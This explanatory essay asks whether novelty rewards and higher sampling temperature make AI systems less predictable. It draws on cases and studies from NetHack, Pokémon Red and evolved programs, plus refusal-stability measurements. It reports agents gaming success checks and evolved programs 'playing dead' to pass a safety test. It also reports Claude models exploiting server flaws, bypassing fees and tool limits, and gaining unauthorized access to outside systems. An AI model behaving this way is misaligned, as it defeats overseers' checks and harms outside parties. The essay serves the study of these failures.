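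Random network distillation stops rewarding the agent for the coin once the agent has learned both faces, but the agent can still get stuck on static, where every frame is new. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports tests in which the agent got stuck when the method received the television's pixels. When the method received only the agent's state, the agent did not get stuck, but late in training it still spent only about half its time in the predictable half of the environment.

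Learning progress is hard to measure in practice. Suppose the coin shows 1 and the model moves its prediction from 0.5 to 0.6. Its squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks like progress. If the next toss shows 0 and the prediction moves back to 0.5, the error on that toss falls from 0.36 to 0.25, which also looks like progress. The agent could collect such rewards forever without learning anything. *Curiosity-Critic* reports that a learning-progress reward based on single samples gave spurious rewards in noisy places and could do worse than moving at random.

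Hou and colleagues trained a second model to predict the average error of the previous version of the agent's model, and rewarded the agent for the difference between that average and the current error. Their agent explored more of a noisy maze and scored higher on noisy Atari games than agents trained with the methods they compared it with. Their proof that the reward tracks information gain assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution, which may not be true of real noise.

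An overseer who knows the bonus and every source of randomness in the environment can often predict where the agent will settle, even though nobody can predict what it will see there. Identifying every source is difficult because even something as ordinary as the boundary between two rooms may be one.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that a persistent bonus may bias the final policy away from the best solution to the task, and notes that designers can reduce the bonus's weight over time. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), which applies curiosity rewards to a chatbot, points out that one type of bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. This type gives each state a fixed value, rewards the agent for moving to a state with a higher value, and penalizes it equally for moving back. Leaving aside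 the discount on later rewards, a round trip then adds no net reward. The curiosity bonuses described here don't generally work this way, because the bonus for the same state changes as the agent learns.

### Water and flowers in Pokémon Red

A programmer named Whidden ran into the noisy-TV problem while training an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. According to Whidden's account, which Dharna and colleagues reproduce, the program stored past screens at reduced resolution and checked them at each step for close matches to the current screen. If it found none, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new screen. This collection of screens worked much like the archive in novelty search.

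The agent soon left the starting room and went outdoors, but then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked around. Their combined movements kept producing screens that counted as new, and these were much easier to find than the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, so the animations stopped earning repeated rewards. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map.

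GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* describes another side effect of the reward. The agent earned rewards only for seeing new things, so it ran away from every battle, and Whidden had to add another reward.

This trap was easy to fix because a person could watch the game and see what was holding the agent's attention. Dharna and colleagues expect that to become harder as tasks become more complex. They also doubt that giving the agent a more abstract view of the screen would remove the problem permanently. An agent that detected only whether flowers were present would ignore their movement, but it might find another endless source of novelty in the abstract view.

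### The hallucinated Oracle

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tried to give an agent a better sense of what is worth exploring. They worked with NetHack, a game in which a player explores a dungeon full of monsters. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens," and asked which was better. They used about 500,000 pairs to train a smaller model that gives each message a score, q. The bonus was

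rⁱ = q/N³

if q was above a threshold, and zero otherwise. N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, so a message earns its full score the first time, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third. The bonus therefore combines the language model's judgment with a strong preference for novelty.

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30% when they combined the bonus with the task reward, while Dharna and colleagues put it at 40% in their later account. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

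However, the agent almost never went past the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. Hallucinating players see monsters as other characters. The agent found another monster and avoided attacking it. If the agent survived long enough, the monster might appear as the Oracle. The program that checked for success relied on what appeared on the screen, so it marked the task complete when this happened.

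The agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues attribute it to combining two rewards that led to acceptable behavior separately. An overseer who tested each reward on its own would have missed it.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers conjectured that their bonus had made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. If so, better exploration will keep uncovering loopholes that weaker methods miss. Consistent with this, random network distillation and two other novelty-based methods made no meaningful progress on the task, so they found neither the Oracle nor the loophole.

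But what the bonus rewarded may matter more than how widely the agent explored. The highest-scoring messages included reports of killing monsters and offers to eat a corpse, and the hallucination trick requires the agent to kill a monster and eat a corpse. When the researchers gave Llama 2 reworded instructions with a very similar meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. The researchers had also changed the game so that agents could eat any item they carried, which complicates comparisons with earlier work.

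To test the conjecture, researchers could keep the language model's scores fixed and vary the strength of the novelty term. They would measure how many kinds of game event each agent encounters and how rarely random play reaches the loopholes it finds. If wider exploration is responsible, agents that encounter more kinds of event should find rarer loopholes, however the instructions are worded. Changing the wording should make the loophole appear or disappear, even among agents that explore equally widely, if the scores are responsible. Researchers would also need to train an agent for just as long without a novelty term, since a strong ordinary optimizer might find the same loophole. Klissarov and colleagues varied the novelty term, but they report the results for the game score and not for the Oracle task.

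The designers also closed the loophole by requiring the agent to be free of hallucinations when it reached the Oracle. The agent could still solve the task, though less often. So the problem was in the success check, which they could fix without removing the bonus.

In another respect, the bonus made the agent behave more as people would expect. NetHack players start with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the game score killed their pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for agents trained only on the bonus, which still achieved a higher score.

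### Safe exploration

An agent rewarded for being surprised can be drawn toward danger. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and moving in between laser gates. They suggest that dangerous situations still earn a bonus because they are hard to get into, so the agent has seen few of them.

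Agents rewarded for curiosity can also learn to avoid danger. Pathak and colleagues' agent learned to dodge and kill enemies in Super Mario Bros. although it received no reward from the game. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, agents trained only on curiosity avoided dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. But they learned this by dying many times in a simulator, and a single failure may destroy a real robot.

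Some recent work tries to make exploration safer by changing what the agent is rewarded for. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares several rewards in grid worlds with random events and fatal dangers. It suggests that an agent could explore safely by balancing the search for information with a drive to control its environment.

A stricter approach limits what the agent may try. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), keeps a set of environment models that are consistent with the data so far. The agent may use only policies that satisfy a safety constraint under the worst of those models. Within that limit, one bonus rewards exploration and another rewards collecting data that would show more policies to be safe.

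Suppose the data show only that a robot needs between 1 and 3 meters to stop. It must then start braking at least 3 meters from a ledge. If tests on open ground narrow the range to between 1 and 1.5 meters, it can get closer before braking.

This lets an overseer predict that the robot will, with high probability, stay off the ledge whatever route it takes. The guarantee requires that one of the models describe the real environment well enough, and it covers only the dangers the designer wrote into the constraint.

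## Did the famous unexpected solutions come from rewarding novelty?

The agent that stayed to watch the flowers in Pokémon Red and the one that hallucinated the Oracle in NetHack were both rewarded for novelty. Dharna and colleagues describe these two cases and 24 others in which AI systems surprised their builders. AI researchers often share such stories as cautionary tales, but most of them involve no reward for novelty.

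### Two collections of stories

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues gathered stories from researchers who run evolution inside computers. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Contributors of the chosen stories became coauthors, so the accounts are mostly first-hand.

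Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman and Clune, extended the project to the rest of AI. They asked for examples on social media and in their own networks, and wrote directly to some researchers who they thought had a good story. Of their 26 cases, 16 contain new first-hand material and 10 come from published papers, interviews and blog posts. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model would deceive or blackmail someone, because they wanted behavior that turned up while researchers were working on something else.

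In both collections, the failed predictions are those of the researchers, who usually knew their systems well.

### Surprises from ordinary scores

One story in the older collection is about a safety check that failed. Charles Ofria was working on a study of high mutation rates, which Wilke and colleagues published in 2001. His "organisms" were short computer programs that copied themselves with occasional mutations. A program that performed certain computing tasks could run its code faster, and so copied itself faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation separately from these gains in speed, so he tried to prevent them.

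Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead".

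Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

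Nothing in this experiment rewarded novelty. Faster programs left more descendants, and the test removed only programs that were fast while being tested, so the programs that did best were slow in the test and fast everywhere else. Ofria had expected every program in the population to have a certain property, but he checked for it under conditions that differed from the ones he cared about.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell described another case, an attempt to evolve a physical oscillator, which is a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. Their hardware was a board of programmable switches that connected components such as transistors. They left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency of such a circuit, to force an unusual solution. Candidate circuits scored points for producing any measurable output, for a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second and for keeping that frequency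 steady.

The search produced a circuit with a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, using the metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from computers in the lab. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the stray signals were stable for that long. An engineer who studied only the circuit diagram could not have predicted the output, because the signal came from outside the circuit.

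Several of the best-known surprises also came from ordinary rewards. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a reinforcement-learning agent was supposed to win races, but its reward was the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

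In OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, hiders earned reward for staying hidden and seekers for finding them. The first version had no boundaries, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the outer walls. Both tricks relied on quirks of the physics simulator.

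AlphaGo's training rewarded winning. Its famous Move 37 against Lee Sedol was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

The most worrying case involves a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnets to hold extremely hot plasma in place. Martin Riedmiller and colleagues trained a controller to keep the plasma stable, and it succeeded for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team never to use the strategy again. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it successfully. The physicists then had the third grade of predictability for this danger, because the new controller could not use those coils whatever else it did.

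Even training that relies heavily on human examples can produce surprises. Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other, learned partly from human play. In one game, playing as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later won the homeland back and finished in a very strong position.

### The humanoid that moved on its hips

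This simulated robot's training did reward diversity. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) developed a form of quality-diversity search for walking robots in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*. The score rewarded moving forward and staying stable, and penalized energy use. The behavior descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground, and these two shares defined the grid of cells.

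The method ranks each new policy by how far its score exceeds the current threshold for its cell, and empty cells start with a low threshold. Suppose one policy scores 500 in an empty cell with a threshold of 0, and a second scores 2,100 in a cell with a threshold of 2,000. The first ranks higher because it exceeds its threshold by 500 and the second by only 100, even though the second walks much better. The search then moves toward policies like the first.

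With the setting Batra and colleagues chose for the humanoid, a cell's threshold rises only a tenth of the way to the new score, in this case from 0 to 50, which favors continued search in that cell for some time. The ranking depends on both new behavior and success at the task, although Dharna and colleagues describe the method as based on novelty search and say it rewards new behavior instead of success.

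Simulations of walking robots usually end a trial when the torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and keeps prolonged thrashing on the floor from obscuring the good steps before it. The researchers removed this limit to see what the method would find. They assumed the cell for gaits in which neither foot touches the ground would stay empty, because a robot shouldn't be able to walk without putting a foot down. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to slide forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

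MAP-Elites had already found something similar with a six-legged robot. Its descriptor was also the share of time each foot touched the ground, and the researchers also thought the cell for zero contact was impossible to fill. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers were puzzled when MAP-Elites filled it, until they watched a video of the robot walking upside down on its elbows.

Both searches probably reached zero foot contact because they rewarded diversity. Each grid had a cell for zero foot contact, and the search was rewarded for filling it. The descriptor also made these results partly predictable, because the researchers knew that any policy in that cell would keep its feet off the ground. They didn't expect such a policy to exist.

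Ordinary scores can lead to similar results, though. In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping they would evolve ways to walk or crawl. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel farther. The humanoid's slide also depended on removing the height limit, because the trial would otherwise have ended when the humanoid fell.

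Lehman and colleagues describe another pair of similar cases. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and used MAP-Elites to search for ways the arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. It found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper open, so that the gripper held the box. In the other, an ordinary evolutionary search was training a simulated arm to reach a target while a bug disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved arm turned its whole body by slowly swinging its elbow one way and then whipping it back. Both searches got around a disabled part, but only MAP-Elites rewarded diversity.

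### Sorting the 26 cases

The table below sorts Dharna and colleagues' cases by whether the training or search rewarded behavior for differing from earlier or other behavior. A "yes" does not mean this reward caused the surprise.

| Case | What earned reward | Novelty or diversity? |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Red agent that watched water and flowers | Screens unlike those already stored | Yes |
| Humanoid that slid on its hips | Good movement for each pattern of foot contact | Yes |
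| NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle | Reaching the Oracle, plus a bonus that shrank with repetition | Yes |
| ACES, a puzzle generator that mislabeled its puzzles | Puzzles covering many combinations of skills | Yes |
| Rainbow Teaming, whose attack prompts fooled its own judge | Unsafe answers to many kinds of prompt | Yes |
| PAIRED, whose level designer favored one agent over another | The gap between two agents' scores | Doubtful |
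| GPT-4 lying to a worker to get past a CAPTCHA | Not fully public | Doubtful |
| Claude 3 Opus remarking that it might be in a test | Not fully public | Doubtful |
| The AI Scientist extending its own time limit | No training, but a request for new research ideas | Doubtful |
| Quantum optics program that beat a supposed limit | No score; it kept useful combinations of parts | Doubtful |
| AlphaGo's Move 37 | Winning | No |
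| Libratus's enormous poker bets | Winnings | No |
| Diplodocus's and Cicero's risky Diplomacy strategies | Results in the game | No |
| Agents that rediscovered strategies from game theory | Their own payoff in repeated games | No |
| CoastRunners boat that circled forever | Game score | No |
| StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recharge | Damage to enemies | No |
| Robot claw that only seemed to hold an object | Human judgments of video clips | No |
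| CycleGAN hiding a photo's details in a map | Realistic maps and accurate reconstructions | No |
| Hide-and-seek agents that exploited the simulator | Hiding or finding | No |
| Doom agent that stopped fireballs from forming | Score in a learned simulation of the game | No |
| StarCraft II agents that handed control to the game's own AI | Winning battles | No |
| Evolved circuit that became a radio | A steady signal at a target frequency | No |
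| Minecraft agent that collected items without making them | Obtaining items | No |
| Language model that turned every story into a wedding party | Positive sentiment | No |
| Tokamak controller that strained the reactor | Stable plasma | No |
| FunSearch's new solutions to a mathematical problem | Score on the problem | No |

Sixteen cases involved only ordinary rewards, five rewarded novelty or diversity, and five are doubtful. PAIRED is doubtful because it aims to train agents on varied levels, but its reward doesn't measure variety. PAIRED rewards the level designer when one agent does well and another does badly. In a robotics experiment, the designer seemed to learn to tell the agents apart and made the task harder for only one of them.

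Competition is also hard to classify. In hide-and-seek, a trick loses value once the other team can counter it, so the reward indirectly favors new tricks. But a trick that nobody can counter keeps earning reward. The hiders who ran away behind a wall won every game, so they had no reward-based reason to try anything else. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, and some of the 16 may have used one. The table leaves out this bonus because it doesn't depend on what the agent has done before.

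Even when a system was rewarded for novelty or diversity, that reward didn't always cause the surprise. It fairly clearly explains only three of the 26 surprises: the Pokémon agent collected the novelty reward itself, ACES's false labels filled its archive, and the humanoid filled a cell that the researchers thought was out of reach. Rainbow Teaming's prompts instead exploited the score for unsafe answers, and the NetHack agent exploited the check for success.

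Most of the cases in the older collection also came from ordinary scores. One of its stories describes a surprise that led to novelty search instead of resulting from it. Kenneth Stanley got the idea while breeding pictures on Picbreeder, when he noticed that the eyes of an alien face had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car.

AI can surprise its builders without being rewarded for novelty. Rewarding novelty would probably have discouraged some of the surprising behavior. The CoastRunners boat went around the same lagoon, the StarCraft agents attacked the same shields, and the language model kept writing about weddings. A reward that shrank with repetition would have made each of these behaviors earn less. The systems might then have found other loopholes, as the Pokémon agent did.

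### What the stories leave out

We still can't tell from the count whether novelty rewards make surprises more common, because nobody knows how many projects of each kind produced no famous surprise. Suppose the 21 clear cases came from 1,000 projects. If 50 of those projects rewarded novelty or diversity, then 5 of the 50 (10%) produced a famous surprise, compared with 16 of the other 950 (1.7%). If 400 of the projects did, the figures would be 1.3% and 2.7%, and novelty rewards would look safer than ordinary ones.

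The way the organizers gathered the stories may also have skewed the count, possibly in both directions. Dharna and colleagues' call for stories gave reward hacking and loopholes as examples, which probably brought in more stories about ordinary rewards. But Lehman helped develop novelty search and Clune helped develop MAP-Elites, so their networks probably include unusually many people who reward novelty.

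Many surprises go unreported because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result. They also warn about hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once someone has explained it. They suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. Such a survey could provide the missing rates if it also covered what each system's training rewarded, though it would still rely on self-reports.

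Most of the stories also lack comparison runs. NetHack is a partial exception, since the agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the hallucination trick.

More recent surprises come from language models with no known novelty reward. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude. The model exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool.

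Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted a police department about a homicide and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case."

Getting around a fee or a tool's limits looks more like persistence with a task than a search for novelty. But Anthropic has not published everything Claude's training rewarded, so these actions belong with the doubtful cases.

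Two other reports from the company include numbers that the older stories lack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The testers had turned on internet access and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

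Rates also depend heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, so the rate for all four was about one in 120 million. The first figure is more useful to someone planning another cybersecurity test, because most of the 481 million transcripts came from other kinds of work.

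None of these figures compares models trained with and without a novelty reward, so they can't tell us what such a reward would change.

### A fair comparison

The humanoid would be a good starting point for a controlled experiment. Researchers could train it with and without the height limit, and with and without a reward for filling new cells. All four versions would use the same simulator, learning algorithm and amount of training. If robots slid on their hips only when the limit was gone and the search rewarded new cells, that reward would be partly responsible. If they also slid after ordinary training without the limit, removing the limit would be enough to explain the behavior.

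As with the NetHack agent, the reward might cause surprises simply by making the search better. To check this, the researchers could train another ordinary version for longer, until its score matched the diversity version's. If the two were then equally surprising, better search would be the likelier explanation. The researchers could also train a version with randomly assigned bonuses, to see whether any disturbance to training has the same effect.

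An archive also has more chances to contain a surprising policy, because ordinary training ends with one policy while an archive with 50 × 50 cells can hold 2,500. Even if each policy had only a one-in-1,000 chance of being surprising, independently of the others, a full archive would contain at least one such policy about 92% of the time. A fair comparison uses equal numbers of policies, for instance one drawn at random from each archive and one from each ordinary run.

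To avoid hindsight bias, people who know the simulator should write down their predictions before they see any results. They could predict how a particular robot will move, how often each gait will appear and what no robot will do, which would cover all three grades of predictability. Other people who don't know how each robot was trained could then watch videos and judge which predictions were right.

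Suppose ordinary training violated one of the "never" predictions in 10% of runs and diversity training did so in 20%. The experiment would need about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Batra and colleagues averaged their main results over four runs per method, which was enough to compare scores but would miss most rare surprises.

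## Does sampling at a higher temperature make a model less reliable?

Temperature is easier to test than a novelty reward, because testers can adjust it on a finished model without changing anything else. Raising it makes individual answers harder to predict. Whether it also makes them worse depends on the question and how far the temperature is raised.

### How temperature changes the odds

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token i a score, zᵢ. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the *softmax*:

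pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

Here exp is the exponential function, n is the number of possible tokens and T is the temperature. Raising T shrinks the differences between the scores, which makes the probabilities more even, and lowering T does the opposite. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so "temperature 0" by convention means always taking the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent method, which is to raise each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

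Suppose a model receives a harmful request and has only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. At temperature 1, the probability of refusal is 0.95, so the odds of refusal are 19 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 19², or 361 to 1. At temperature 2, they become √19, or about 4.4 to 1. The table shows the results over 20 independent tries, such as 20 users each sending the request once.

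| Temperature | Probability of refusal | Chance that at least one of 20 tries begins an answer | Average number of such tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 5% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 64% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 98% | 3.7 |

The first token doesn't settle the whole reply, since a model can begin to answer and then decline.

Temperature also never changes which token is most likely. If refusal had a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1, greedy decoding would never choose it, while temperature 2 would raise its probability to 0.45. Lowering the temperature makes the model give its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is good.

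Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before choosing one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes *nucleus sampling*, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 0.9 and the software applies it after the temperature. At temperature 1, the refusal token passes the limit by itself, so the software discards the other token and the model always begins with a refusal. At temperature 2, the refusal token's probability is only 0.81, so the software keeps both tokens. An overseer therefore needs to know the limit as well as the temperature.

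### Refusals become less consistent

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts from two public test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled the 70,080 answers as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt's stability was the share of its answers with the most common label, so four refusals and one partial compliance would score 0.8.

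Average stability within a temperature fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. In other words, the share of answers that departed from the prompt's usual label rose from 2.3% to 5.8%. The share of prompts with at least one such departure among their five answers rose much more:

| Model | Label changed, temperature 0 | Label changed, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
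| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Across all 20 answers, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. Some changed only between partial answer and refusal, and the figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted both as refusals.

Most prompts were stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as judge, the median prompt got the same label all 20 times, while 14.3% of prompts had a stability score below 0.8. With Claude as judge, that figure was 10.4%, so the choice of judge also affects the result. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group and requests about self-harm the most stable, perhaps because safety training gives clearer guidance on self-harm.

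A higher temperature didn't make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen cautions that some of the high-temperature answers may have been too incoherent to count as help. Another possible reason, based on the softmax formula, is that extra randomness also makes a model refuse some prompts it usually answers. An overseer who cared only about average compliance would therefore have had no reason to lower the temperature, but one who needed the same request to get the same decision every time would have.

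### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Greedy decoding involves no chance, so none of the labels should have changed at temperature 0. Some changed because Claude, the judge, sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. This accounts for at least 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 prompts whose labels changed. But the models' answers often differed too. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same answer five times for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

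The differences begin with rounding. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last digit.

In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" assigns a probability of 0.500 to "eggs" and 0.499 to "butter". A tiny rounding difference can make "butter" more likely, and the rest of the recipe may then be different.

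Rounding can't be the whole explanation, since the same additions in the same order always give the same result. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab with finding that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) confirms that a model can produce different text from the same prompt depending on whether it processes the prompt alone or in a batch.

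*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical effects are negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The effects may therefore change a borderline refusal but should not change a near-certain one.

Engineers can fix much of this. Thinking Machines Lab released code whose results don't depend on the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that widely used serving software has begun to adopt it. Joshi and colleagues say the code still slows the system noticeably. It also can't help if a provider replaces a model but keeps its name.

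With such code in place, an operator can make even high-temperature sampling repeatable by saving the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. An investigator could then reproduce an answer exactly after an incident, even though nobody could have predicted it.

### What a higher temperature buys

People raise the temperature to get more varied answers, and up to a point it works. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B from 0.25 to 1 made its molecules more diverse without reducing the share that were valid. Above 1, the model got worse at meeting the requirements it was given.

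The gains in creative writing look smaller. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation between temperature and the novelty of stories, and a moderate one between temperature and incoherence. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) reports that novelty changed little as temperature rose in several heavily trained models, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, but grew more in smaller or less heavily trained ones. Training may have narrowed the range of outputs from the heavily trained models, a problem the next section discusses.

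Other methods often add more variety than raising the temperature. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked people and GPT-4o for fitness product ideas. The model's ideas were less varied than people's, and raising the temperature did not close the gap. Its ideas became more varied than people's when the researchers gave it the persona of a different ordinary person in each session and told it to draft short titles, make them more distinct and then write out the ideas.

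*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reports getting close to human diversity by using similar prompts and by pooling ideas from different companies' models. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model thinking in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 produced about as much diversity as one thinking in English at temperature 2.

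Raising the temperature affects every token, including those with only one right choice. It can add variety to the names a model picks for a story's hero, but it also makes a wrong digit in a sum more likely. Suppose a calculation takes 100 tokens, each with one right choice at a probability of 0.999 and one wrong choice, and a single error ruins the result. At temperature 1, the model gets the calculation right about 90% of the time. At temperature 2, the probability of each right choice falls to 0.969, and the model gets the calculation right about 4% of the time.

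Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, traced the loss of accuracy in mathematics at higher temperatures to wrong choices at sensitive points in the output. They trained a small classifier to detect these points and switch to greedy decoding there, which gave a better balance between quality and diversity.

At very high temperatures, models sample tokens that don't fit the context. Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, counted how many tokens it took to make up 95% of the probability at a typical step. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number rose from about 1 at lower temperatures to about 131 at temperature 1.5, where the text became incoherent.

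### Keeping refusals at high temperature

A developer who still wants a high temperature for creative work can protect refusals separately. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts each reply greedily and compares its opening words with a list of the model's usual refusal openings. If the words stop matching, the software discards them and samples the whole reply at the high temperature. Otherwise, it finishes the refusal greedily and returns it.

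One study tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model ought to answer. Three AI judges voted on whether each reply was a refusal, and their verdict agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 45 of 50 sampled replies.

Among prompts that a model refused at temperature 0, ordinary sampling at temperature 2 kept 91.9% of the refusals on average, and the new method kept 98.3%. The difference was larger over ten replies to the same prompt. With ordinary sampling, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. With the new method, the range was 1.5% to 11.9%.

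If every prompt had independently lost its refusal in 8.1% of replies, about 57% of prompts would have lost at least one refusal in ten replies. The observed figures are lower partly because they leave out garbled replies, and probably also because the losses cluster on borderline prompts, as the label changes did in Larsen's experiment. The calculation with 20 tries therefore applies to one prompt at a time, and an average refusal rate can't replace it.

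The method added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for requests that the model didn't refuse, and at least 98.1% of these requests still got ordinary high-temperature sampling. A variant that also uses the model's internal activity added at most 0.5%.

The method's list misses refusals with unusual wording, including about a fifth of Qwen 2.5's refusals, although most of those prompts got a refusal at temperature 2 anyway. The method also copies the model's mistakes at temperature 0, so it preserves needless refusals and adds no protection where the model would have complied. Howard and colleagues present their result as a measurement, not a guarantee. If the list were complete and greedy decoding were fully repeatable, an overseer could predict that a model that refuses a prompt at temperature 0 would refuse it at every temperature.

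### How many tests a rare failure needs

Earlier conversations don't affect sampling. If the model, prompt and settings stay the same, the ten-thousandth answer comes from the same probabilities as the first. Novelty search and curiosity rewards lack this stability. A higher temperature makes any single output harder to predict, but developers can still measure how often different outputs occur, so the remedy is to test repeatedly with the settings that users will get.

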